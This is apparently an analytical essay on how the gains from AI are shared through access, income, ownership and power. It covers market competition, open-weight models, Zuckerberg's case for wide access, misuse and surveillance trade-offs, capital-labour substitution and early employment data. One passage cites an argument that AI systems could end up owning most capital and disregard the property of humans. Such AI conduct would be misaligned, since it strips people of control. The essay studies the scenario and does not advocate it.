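Wide use of a technology doesn't settle who gets the money or who makes the decisions. Billions of people use Facebook for free, but its profits go to shareholders, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls its parent company. When Altman calls for cheap and widely available superintelligence, he is mainly talking about access, the ability to use AI. People could also share the income from AI, through wages, profits or government payments. They could share ownership of the assets that earn the profits, such as chips, data centres and company stock. Or they could share power, meaning they have a say in decisions and others can't ignore it.

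Suppose a bookkeeper with no savings loses her job to AI but has a free AI assistant that is better than any lawyer, doctor or teacher she could have hired. It helps her challenge a parking fine, explains her blood tests and teaches her Portuguese. Professionals used to charge $5,000 a month for this much help, so by one measure she is better off than when she earned $3,000. But the help doesn't give her money for rent, and she can't sell it because everyone has the same assistant. She owns no shares, so she gets nothing when the company behind the assistant doubles its profits. She can vote in elections, but she has no say in what the assistant refuses to do or whether it will still be free next year.

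People can have some of the four without the rest in other ways too. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds technology shares gets income from AI even if he never uses it, but the fund's managers vote the shares.

### What cheap AI is worth to its users

There are good reasons to expect the bookkeeper's assistant to stay cheap. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes the market for large AI models as close to Bertrand competition, in which companies selling nearly identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. On a ranking in which users compare answers, the best model had only a 57.7 per cent chance of beating the one from the fourth-placed company. The cost of generating a given amount of text with OpenAI's models fell by 92 per cent in less than 20 months. By November 2024, OpenAI charged $1 for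 100,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) from its GPT-4o model, a price probably close to its own cost.

Companies were still competing on price two years later. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, found in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Google's new model matched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. But the total bill can rise even as the price per token falls. If the price drops by 92 per cent and an agent uses a hundred times as many tokens as a chatbot did, the job costs eight times as much. A free assistant may therefore be much weaker than the AI that a company pays to run all day.

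Users have usually ended up with most of the value of new technology. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators captured about 2.2 per cent (range 1.3 to 3.3) of the total gains from innovation in American non-farm business between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. In his model, an inventor who cuts the cost of a product from $100 to $60 at first charges $62.80, keeping an estimated 7 per cent or so of the saving. Patents then expire and rivals copy the idea, so the extra profit shrinks by roughly a fifth each year, to less than 40 cents per sale after ten years.

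This is good evidence for the optimists, but it is compatible with very unequal results. Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on investment. If companies spend $10 trillion on data centres and earn an ordinary 8 per cent, their owners receive $800 billion a year that his estimate leaves out. The estimate is also an average, and he notes that drug companies appear to keep a substantial part of the value of their inventions while the patents last. He also didn't study how the remaining 98 per cent is divided among everyone else, including the firms that benefit from cheap bookkeeping and the bookkeepers who lose their wages.

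Nordhaus doubted that internet companies would capture a much larger share of the value they created than other companies had, because information is so cheap to copy. He was writing in 2004, the year Google went public and Facebook began. Users may well have received most of the value these companies created, but the total was so large that a small share made the founders extraordinarily rich.

Free access has spread quickly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and Google's Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (October 2026). AI has spread more slowly at work. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees used it in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it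 daily. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. That could mean AI has created little value so far, or that competition has passed the value on to customers.

### Why a few companies could keep more

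A leading model is expensive to develop, but serving one more user costs little, which favours large companies. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and that spending on computing for leading models has grown about 3.09-fold a year. At that rate, training a leading model would require about $350 billion of computing by 2030. They expect the growth to slow eventually, since no industry can grow faster than the whole economy forever.

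The number of companies that can survive depends on whether development costs or revenues grow faster. If customers pay developers a total of $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer has to spend $10 billion a year on development to keep up, six companies can break even. If development costs then triple each year while that margin doubles, there is room for four companies after one year, two after two years and one after three. If the margin grows faster than development costs, there is room for more companies each year.

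Korinek and Vipra compare this with online platforms, where years of fierce competition ended with a few dominant companies. One cause of that concentration is weaker for AI, because a person who uses ChatGPT gains little directly when others join, whereas a social network is useless without other people. But AI that speeds up AI research could let the leading company keep extending its lead, and the platforms had no equivalent.

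So far, there has been more competition than this reasoning suggests. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in 2023, OpenAI was well ahead of everybody. By November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. In November 2026, the top three models in Artificial Analysis's ranking came from three different companies.

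Competition among AI developers doesn't eliminate their suppliers' profits. A Wells Fargo report cited by Korinek and Vipra put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98 per cent in early 2024. If an AI answer costs a customer one cent, and 0.7 cents of that pays for chips that cost their maker 0.2 cents, the chip maker keeps half a cent however hard the developers compete. Any part of that half cent beyond the return needed to get the chips designed and made is economic rent. Several suppliers of computing power also make models or invest in companies that do. Google designs its own chips and trains its own models, and by 2024 Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI. A supplier in this position could favour its own models or limit a rival's access to computing power.

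A high market share alone doesn't prove that a company can overcharge. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that a market can become more concentrated because efficient firms win customers. Better evidence would be prices that stay far above cost for years while new companies fail to enter.

OpenAI's valuation implies that investors expect it to charge more than its costs. The company was worth $157 billion in its October 2024 funding round and $500 billion when employees sold shares a year later. Investors who want a 10 per cent return on $500 billion need profits of about $50 billion a year. That is less than 0.05 per cent of world output, so shareholders could become very rich while users still received nearly all of the value.

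Companies and governments can also restrict or withdraw access. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *小扎炮轰AI末日论！超级智能要人人可用，少数人控制才危险* (2026), only institutions that passed a vetting process could use Claude Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind. The export controls that halted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), after businesses that relied on Fable had been without it for almost three weeks.

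### Open weights as a way of sharing

Open-weight models are safe from such withdrawals, and they cost nothing to download. Korinek and Vipra observe that a price of zero is ideal in economic theory, because one more copy takes nothing from anyone else. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

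A three-month lag matters more when progress is faster. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, an open model three months behind can complete tasks about 60 per cent as long as the leader's. If it doubled every month, the open model's tasks would be one-eighth as long. Raschka's comparison also leaves out the models that companies keep for themselves.

Running a free model still costs money. The largest models need much more hardware than a home computer has, so a bookkeeper would have to rent it, and a bank with ten thousand chips would get far more out of the same model. The supply of open models also depends on the interests of the companies that make them. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it lost little by giving away its Llama models. It had also started late, and Korinek and Vipra think openness was at first the only way for it to matter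 in the market. Its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which kept rival social networks from benefiting. A company that earns most of its money by selling access to its models would have to give up that revenue to do the same.

### When everyone has the same tool

Wide access to AI spreads the gains best where one person's success doesn't depend on another's failure. A hundred people with a good AI doctor can all be healthier. But wide access can't give everyone an advantage over everyone else. If a hundred people apply for one job and AI writes each of them a perfect application, still only one person gets the job.

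In a contest, the side with more money can regain its advantage by spending more, even when both sides use the same model. Suppose each side's chance of winning a lawsuit equals its share of the total spent on AI lawyers. Two people who spend $100 each have even chances, and they still do if the model becomes ten times better for both. If one spends $9,900 instead, their chance of winning rises to 99 per cent.

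*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) gives a deeper reason why access to AI may not bring power. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but is stating his personal views, argues that political and military power has always rested on labour. Rulers needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, so they had to bargain with them. If machines do the fighting and data centres supply the tax revenue, a government could ignore its citizens even if they all have excellent AI assistants.

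### Superintelligence for everyone

Zuckerberg made the best-known argument for wide access in a Wall Street Journal op-ed. Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), published on 28 July, quotes him as saying that the defining question of the age is who will have access to superintelligence. 凤凰网 gives the op-ed's title as "The AI Future Is for Everyone" and notes that by access he means the ability to use superintelligence, not legal ownership or the release of every model. He published a longer version, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August.

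Zuckerberg believes safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court without deserving to. He expects that if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now, when many people can't afford good representation. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business. He also thinks no single superintelligence could be benevolent towards everyone, because people's values conflict.

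The lawyer example is convincing if good lawyers on both sides help a judge find the right answer, but less so if the side with more computing wins. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and to auction extra computing to those who will pay. Zuckerberg expects the auction to direct computing to whatever people collectively find most valuable, but a bid depends on what people can afford as well as what they need. A hedge fund that expects to make $1 million from an hour of computing will outbid a sick person who has $50.

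Zuckerberg acknowledges that recursive self-improvement could upset the balance. A self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined with a fraction of the world's computing. At that rate, a system with 1 per cent of the computing would match the rest of the world, and one with 2 per cent would have about twice the effective computing of everyone else. He wants companies to commit "the significant majority" of their computing to people's own goals and use some of the remainder for self-improvement. If his figure is right, a majority would be far too little to keep the balance unless people's assistants became more efficient at about the same pace.

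### Dangerous users and the power to watch them

Wide access also gives powerful AI to people who want to do harm. The AI Safety Book's chapter *Distribution* argues that open access makes misuse by members of the public more likely, while tight control makes misuse by officials and elites more likely.

The online essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* emphasizes the first danger (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). A firearm gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but someone with superintelligence could invent new weapons or build better AI. According to the essay, society can't prepare a defence against every weapon somebody might invent, so it would have to stop people from making them. As chips and factories become smaller and more scattered, that would require watching almost everyone closely. Whoever did the watching would then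 hold the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to prevent.

The number of users makes this worry serious. If a billion people have such a system and one in 100 million tries to cause a catastrophe, there are ten attempts. If defences have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. This risk is just under 10 per cent if the chance of stopping each attempt is 99 per cent, and it falls to 1 per cent only if that chance is 99.9 per cent.

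The essay also argues that control by one person or a small group may be the least bad option, and puts the chance of a good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent. This argument is much weaker. It assumes that a ruler with nothing to fear would become kinder over the decades, but nobody has ever been that secure. People who win a struggle for absolute power are also unlikely to be typical, and even a few per cent chance of permanent tyranny is a very high risk. The essay itself treats slowing down as the better choice. It also accepts that spreading today's open-weight models probably makes the world safer, and disagrees with Zuckerberg only about AI that can invent weapons or greatly improve itself.

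Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power than criminals and sometimes better models. He wants developers to give governments early versions of new models so that officials can repair critical systems before the release. For biological weapons, he would rather restrict dangerous materials than knowledge, and he would change his strategy if harmful cases began to appear. Waiting for cases is sensible when each does limited damage, but the first engineered pandemic could kill millions. He also promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what users do, which is hard to reconcile with his wish for developers to help the police identify people who misuse AI.

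The website Intelligence Curse offers a way out, which is to build technology that removes the threat of catastrophe and so takes away the main reason to centralise control. Whether this can work depends on several facts about attack and defence:

| Question | Answer that favours wide access | Answer that favours restriction |
|---|---|---|
| How fast do repairs spread? | AI finds a flaw once, and every affected computer has the repair within days. | Hospitals and power stations run old software that nobody can replace for years. |
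| What do attackers lack? | They still need rare materials and practical skill, which a few suppliers and laboratories control. | They lack only instructions, and ordinary supplies are enough. |
| Does extra computing help defenders? | The police have a thousand times as much as the attackers and discover most plots in time. | Once a model can design the weapon, more computing adds little protection. |
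| Can society survive a failure? | An attack costs money, and people learn from it. | A single success kills millions. |

Software probably favours defenders in the long run, because a fix costs almost nothing to copy and Zuckerberg may be right that AI will eventually make most code verifiably secure. Biology looks worse for defenders, who have to protect billions of people from an attacker who needs only one pathogen to work. The first COVID vaccines received emergency approval about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and many countries waited much longer for doses.

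The delay before open models catch up gives defenders some time. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. If defenders get a new model first and need three months to repair the most important software, open models will arrive too late to exploit those flaws. If they need a year to make and distribute a vaccine, a similar delay would be too short, and the case for restricting the specific ability to make pathogens is much stronger. A government could inspect the companies that make DNA to order, which is far less intrusive than monitoring every computer, but this would work only as long as people couldn't easily make the DNA at home.

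## What happens to wages when machines can do the work

Most people of working age live on their wages. How AI affects those wages depends largely on whether machines make people's work more valuable or replace it. A workshop with five carpenters and one hammer gains a lot from a second hammer. Once every carpenter has one, a sixth hammer adds almost nothing unless there is a sixth carpenter to use it. So as hammers become more plentiful, their owners have to charge less for each one, and carpenters can ask for higher wages.

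Economists call capital and labour gross complements if more capital raises labour's share of income, and gross substitutes if it lowers that share. They are gross complements when the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between the two, is below 1, and gross substitutes when it is above 1. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5 per cent more machinery per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 20 per cent more, it is 2.

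The table describes an imaginary economy in which workers initially receive 60 per cent of income. Capital per worker then grows tenfold, and nothing else changes. The figures come from a standard formula, *Y* = (0.4*K*^ρ + 0.6*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and ρ is 1 − (1/elasticity).

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour share afterwards | Wage compared with before | Total income of capital owners compared with before |
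|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 2.4 times | a quarter |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 32% | 1.9 times | 5.9 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 13% | unchanged | 10 times |

At an elasticity of 2, wages nearly double even though labour's share of income falls by almost half. At 0.5, the owners have ten times as much capital but earn only a quarter of what they did before. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain this fall in owners' income in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, by comparing capital to oases in a desert. One owner who digs a new oasis gets richer. If all the owners dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises, and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks it.

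In the past, capital and labour have mostly behaved like complements. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which makes sense if firms are short of it. This is why investment has tended to raise wages, although British workers waited decades for higher wages during the industrial revolution.

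### Trammell and Patel's argument

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the wealth of the rich tends to grow faster than everyone else's, so inequality keeps rising until a war or some other shock interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital lowered its own returns and raised wages. They expect AI to make him right. Their argument runs roughly like this:

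1. Full automation will make capital a gross substitute for labour.
2. As capital accumulates, its share of income will therefore rise towards 100 per cent.
3. People own capital much more unequally than they earn income.
4. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns.
5. Without strong redistribution, and without wars or spendthrift heirs to break up fortunes, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who were richest when the transition happened, or to their heirs.

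They define full automation as a state in which machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. They added this definition in January 2026 and made clear that people might still work, possibly for very high wages, but production would no longer need them. The thousandth robot is then about as useful as the hundredth, because it can work without a person.

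If wages make up almost none of national income, the distribution of income matches the distribution of capital. The US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, so if all wealth earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Inequality would probably rise, because the capital poorer people own is less useful to an automated economy. Real estate accounts for about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Company shares are a much better claim on an automated economy, but the richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares and the poorer half own 1 per cent. The Gini coefficient for share ownership is over 0.9.

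The highest income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise the income Gini to about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. They chose 0.95 as an illustration rather than deriving it from a model, but the figures on share ownership make that level plausible.

Differences in saving and returns would widen the gap further. Suppose one family starts with ten times as much wealth as another, and its fortune grows by 8 per cent a year while the other's grows by 5. After a century it is about 167 times as rich. In the past, heirs squandered fortunes and the founders of new companies overtook families with inherited wealth. Trammell and Patel expect family trusts to stop more heirs from squandering their fortunes, and existing investors to own the AI systems that found new companies. They conclude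 that only a steep worldwide tax on capital could keep inequality within bounds.

The claim about returns is the weakest part of this argument. It relies on rich investors having better access to private companies, which held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. But in June 2026, in Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Trammell guessed that investing in the whole market will keep getting easier for ordinary people despite this trend. Easier access would still help only people who have money to invest.

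### Work that customers want a person to do

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, argues in *What will be scarce?* that people could still have well-paid work even if machines could make everything, as long as customers insist on dealing with a human. Imas calls such work the relational sector. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality, and already employs nearly 50 million people in the United States. A doctor could leave every task to AI except telling patients their diagnosis and supporting them afterwards, and many patients might pay extra for a human to do that.

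Farming offers a precedent. About 40 per cent of American workers were farmers in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent are now. Machines made food cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things. Imas cites research that attributes more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

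Imas and his colleagues also asked people to bid for art prints. People valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy, and a print made with AI 21 per cent more. This suggests that people think of AI products as endlessly reproducible, but a preference for unique art doesn't show that they would pay for human accountants.

Trammell shows how much even a mild preference for human work could matter. In an essay of his own, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he supposes that a person's satisfaction is

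u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so nobody in this example cares very much about the human touch. One more unit of machine-made goods adds 10e^−K, and one more unit of human services adds e^−L. Market prices are proportional to these amounts, which makes labour's share of spending

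Le^−L / (Le^−L + 10Ke^−K).

The number of people is limited, so L stays at 1 while the number of machines grows. Labour's share is about 9 per cent at K = 1, 52 per cent at K = 5 and 99 per cent at K = 10. At K = 10, people have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them, and a unit of human services costs about 810 times as much as a unit of machine-made goods. Labour's share would also approach 100 per cent with a different number in place of the 10 in the formula, as long as there is a ceiling on the satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide.

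### Why Trammell doubts his own example

Trammell thinks this outcome is possible but unlikely. Machines can't multiply natural beaches, historical artefacts or mineral deposits either, and patents keep some goods scarce by design. If people valued a fixed supply of beaches exactly as much as human services, labour's share could never exceed half. Both kinds of spending are far from dominating an economy today. Mining makes up 1.2 per cent of US output, and arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent.

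Goods used in contests, such as weapons, legal services and advertising, also stay valuable, because each side still wants more than its rivals have. If the price of a robot soldier halves each time the total number doubles, military spending remains a constant share of the economy. If the larger army always wins, the price needn't fall at all, and the military share can keep growing.

Some people may also be very hard to satisfy. A person who wants to live for thousands of years, or a utilitarian who wants to create as many happy artificial minds as possible, could find a use for a millionth robot. Such people have reason to save more than others, so over time they would own most of the wealth, and the economy would produce what they want.

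Even free human services take up the customer's time. Trammell shows this with a second formula, u = (1 − L)N(1 − e^−K) + L, in which L is the fraction of their time that people spend on human services and N is the quality of the machine-made alternatives. Time is worth 1 when spent on human services and N(1 − e^−K) when spent on the alternatives, so people stop using human services altogether once the second value passes 1. The formula exaggerates this effect because it leaves out any taste for variety, but people already spend much more on films than on live theatre.

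Trammell's most persuasive doubt concerns the fixed ceiling in his first formula, since new products can raise it. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Singers still earn a negligible share of income, because inventors came up with cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. To allow for this, Trammell changes the first term of the formula to N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N is the ceiling on what machine-made goods can provide. If inventors raise N in step with production, so that K is always twice N, labour's share falls from 21 per cent at K = 10 to less than 3 per cent at K = 100. AI would make it easier to invent new products as well as to produce the old ones.

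Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall and claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. He points to billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell answered in the comments that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human services since the Dark Ages. Average incomes have since grown hundreds of times larger, yet people spend almost nothing on human performers. Both cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, while labour's share of national income fell as the country grew richer.

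Trammell is probably right that the habits of today's rich are a poor guide to a future with different products. But performers are a small part of what Imas has in mind. Teaching and health care have taken up a growing share of rich economies, and nobody knows how much of that growth comes from people wanting human contact, because until recently no machine could do the work. In the June discussion, Imas proposed measuring this by offering people the same service with and without a human and recording how much more they would pay for the human.

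### Whether capital would keep accumulating

Even if machines can replace workers, capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent only if people keep building more machines. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that they would. An investor buys another machine only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value plus a reward for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year. AI chips lose value fast because better ones keep appearing. If they lose 30 per cent a year, a new chip has to earn about 33 per cent of its price each year.

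Suppose that capital in the imaginary economy with an elasticity of 2 earns 40 per cent a year at first. If investors require a return of 33 per cent, they stop adding capital once the stock has roughly doubled, and the capital share settles just under half. If they require only 10 per cent, they keep adding capital indefinitely, because the return in this example never falls below 16 per cent. The capital share then approaches 100 per cent.

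Trammell and Patel's result requires more than easy substitution, and Albrecht is right that they pass over the cases in between. His argument about chips is less convincing. A chip loses value quickly because next year's chip does the same work for less money, so each dollar of saving also buys more computing. Albrecht also allows that the capital share might reach 70 or 80 per cent in the intermediate case, which would greatly increase inequality if ownership stayed as concentrated as it is now.

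Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Albrecht misses the point by asking how easily capital replaces labour in a world where it has already done so. In *Dos Capital*, he accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but asks why human beings would still own the capital. He argues that they may not keep it, whether or not the law lets AI systems hold property. If it does, the systems that invest best will end up with most of the capital. If it doesn't, AI systems will find it hard to do business, and they may have little reason to respect the property of people who are no longer useful to them.

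Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality matters much in itself. He would gladly have a thousand times his present income while somebody else owned a galaxy, provided the owner couldn't use that wealth to rule him. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, by the analyst Ben Thompson, goes further, suggesting that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything. That doesn't follow, because people with neither wages nor capital would have nothing to pay with. Mowshowitz points out that a very small tax could keep them in comfort, but someone would have to be able and willing to collect it.

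### How wages can rise while labour's share falls

Trammell and Patel's argument is about shares of income. The most useful model of the level of wages is in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) by Pascual Restrepo of Yale, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work with enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, doing science and growing food, while supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. In the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it, and some of the supplementary work may stay entirely with people.

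The cost of computing then sets an upper limit on wages. If AI can do an hour of bookkeeping with $12 of computing, no firm will pay a bookkeeper more than $12 an hour. But the wage doesn't fall to zero, because the computing that the bookkeeper saves has other uses. In Restrepo's model, as in the last row of the table, workers whom machines can replace perfectly still earn a wage, but it stops growing with the economy. Albrecht, by contrast, writes that labour would be worthless in that case.

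If AI can do all work, output in the model is

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the amount of computing power, H is the amount it would take to do everything that people do, and A is the output from each unit. Suppose that H is 100. When Q is also 100, labour receives half of all income. When Q reaches 9,900, labour receives 1 per cent, although total wages are exactly the same as before. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all computers together might one day perform 10^54. On those figures, labour's share would be too small to measure.

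Total wages in the model never fall below their level before AI. A representative group of workers who moved to a town where nobody used AI could produce as much per person as before, and so earn their old wages. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, their move would raise total output, which can't happen in a market where everyone is already employed as productively as possible.

This argument is about workers as a whole, so surgeons might gain while translators lose. It also assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce resources. If a farmer grows crops worth $100,000 a year and a data centre offers $150,000 a year to rent the same field, the farmer can't match the offer. A town without AI would face the same competition for land and energy, and its people could end up poorer than their grandparents. Restrepo accepts this but expects AI to also increase the supply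 of energy and usable land. Trammell also thinks wages could fall to zero, for instance if machine-made experiences became so good that human services weren't worth anyone's time.

The path to this future could be smooth or very rough. If computing power is scarce, firms automate one task after another as they can afford it. Total wages rise steadily, though pay falls temporarily for workers whose tasks are next to be automated. If computing power is plentiful and methods for automating tasks arrive one at a time, firms automate each task as soon as AI learns to do it. People who can still do something that AI can't may earn very high wages, but their pay drops at once when AI learns the last of their tasks, so even many years of high wages wouldn't show that their pay is secure.

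Imas and Trammell, in their June discussion with Patel, considered another danger, that AI might displace many workers before it creates enough wealth to compensate them. The researcher Molly Kinder calls this the "messy middle." Suppose a firm replaces an employee who earned $100,000, and the employee finds another job at $60,000. If the AI costs $95,000, the firm saves only $5,000, far less than the employee's $40,000 loss. If the AI costs $10,000, the firm saves $90,000, more than twice the loss.

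Trammell thinks the first situation would be rare, because AI good enough to replace so many people would probably also be much cheaper than they are. Imas is more worried about a slow version of it. American telephone companies took about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, to automate their operators' work, and many of the operators moved into worse-paid jobs. Imas expects governments to react to a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points, as they reacted to COVID, but perhaps not to a gradual fall in pay.

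### Jobs and pay in 2025 and 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the most closely watched study so far, compares occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. It uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by 16 per cent relative to the less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. Pay changed little, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI does the task itself instead of helping a person do it.

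*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) presents the three economists' revision, which extends the data to June 2026. They still found no widespread loss of jobs, but the gap for young workers had reached 19 per cent. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026) reports that the gap was about 15 per cent in July 2025 on the same measure, and that it grew mainly because firms hired fewer people, not because they dismissed more.

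A gap of 19 per cent could arise if young workers' employment stayed level in exposed occupations and grew by 23 per cent in the others, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost their jobs. The economists themselves advise caution because the gap shrinks when they take education into account, part of it appeared before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys.

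*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used one of those surveys, the US government's monthly household survey, to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree in June, July and August 2026. It found no statistically significant rise in recent graduates' relative unemployment. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' unemployment rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Both studies could be right, since a graduate who hoped to write software but now works in a shop is not counted as unemployed.

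In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, sorted 321 occupations by AI exposure, based on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, and compared them from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 per cent lower in highly exposed occupations, but employment showed no detectable change. The decline was 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3 per cent for service workers, with no significant decline for top earners. They estimated the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

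Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the reverse, a change in employment with little change in pay. The studies cover different workers and define exposure differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But pay in low-wage jobs rose unusually fast after the pandemic and then more slowly, and in a comparison that starts in 2023, some of that slowdown could easily look like an effect of AI.

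Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3 per cent, or fewer than 40 people, said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6 per cent had found a job that didn't exist before AI and 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion. The survey could undercount losses, because workers often don't know why an employer let them go, and someone who was never hired has no job loss to report.

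Labour's share of national income has changed slowly, if at all. Trammell and Patel note that the capital share has recently been as high as 44 per cent in American non-farm business, but is lower and steadier in the economy as a whole. In the June discussion, Imas cited research that finds no fall in the labour share when economists use consistent accounting rules. The decline that Hubmer studied took place over decades, most of them before people used chatbots at work.

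These results are to be expected while so few employees use AI every day and nearly every business still needs people. They are very weak evidence about full automation, because the elasticity of substitution could change once production no longer needs human labour. In Restrepo's model, a group's wages can keep rising until AI can do all of the group's tasks. In his discussion with Patel, Trammell suggested a more direct sign, which is capital's share of the income from a product when economists count all the work that goes into it, including making the machines that make it. For American computers and electronics, that share is about half and has been very stable. Nobody has yet found a product for which it is close to 100 per cent.

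## Whether invention can be directed to favour workers

Whether machines replace people depends partly on which machines people choose to invent. Incentives can change what inventors work on. When the American Civil War cut off Lancashire's usual supply of cotton, British inventors turned to machines that could handle Indian cotton, which was harder to clean. When oil prices rose in the 1970s, carmakers worked harder on fuel-efficient engines. Governments may therefore be able to encourage inventions that raise wages.

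The most thorough economic analysis of this idea is *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz. It examines how to guide innovation so that it creates better-paid jobs, and when doing so stops being worthwhile. Part of their motive is that US output per person has roughly doubled since 1980, while the median real wage has grown by barely 10 per cent, as Korinek notes in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*. Korinek acknowledges in a policy memo, *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, that globalisation and changes in institutions also held wages down, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of technology.

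### Why firms overlook the effect on wages

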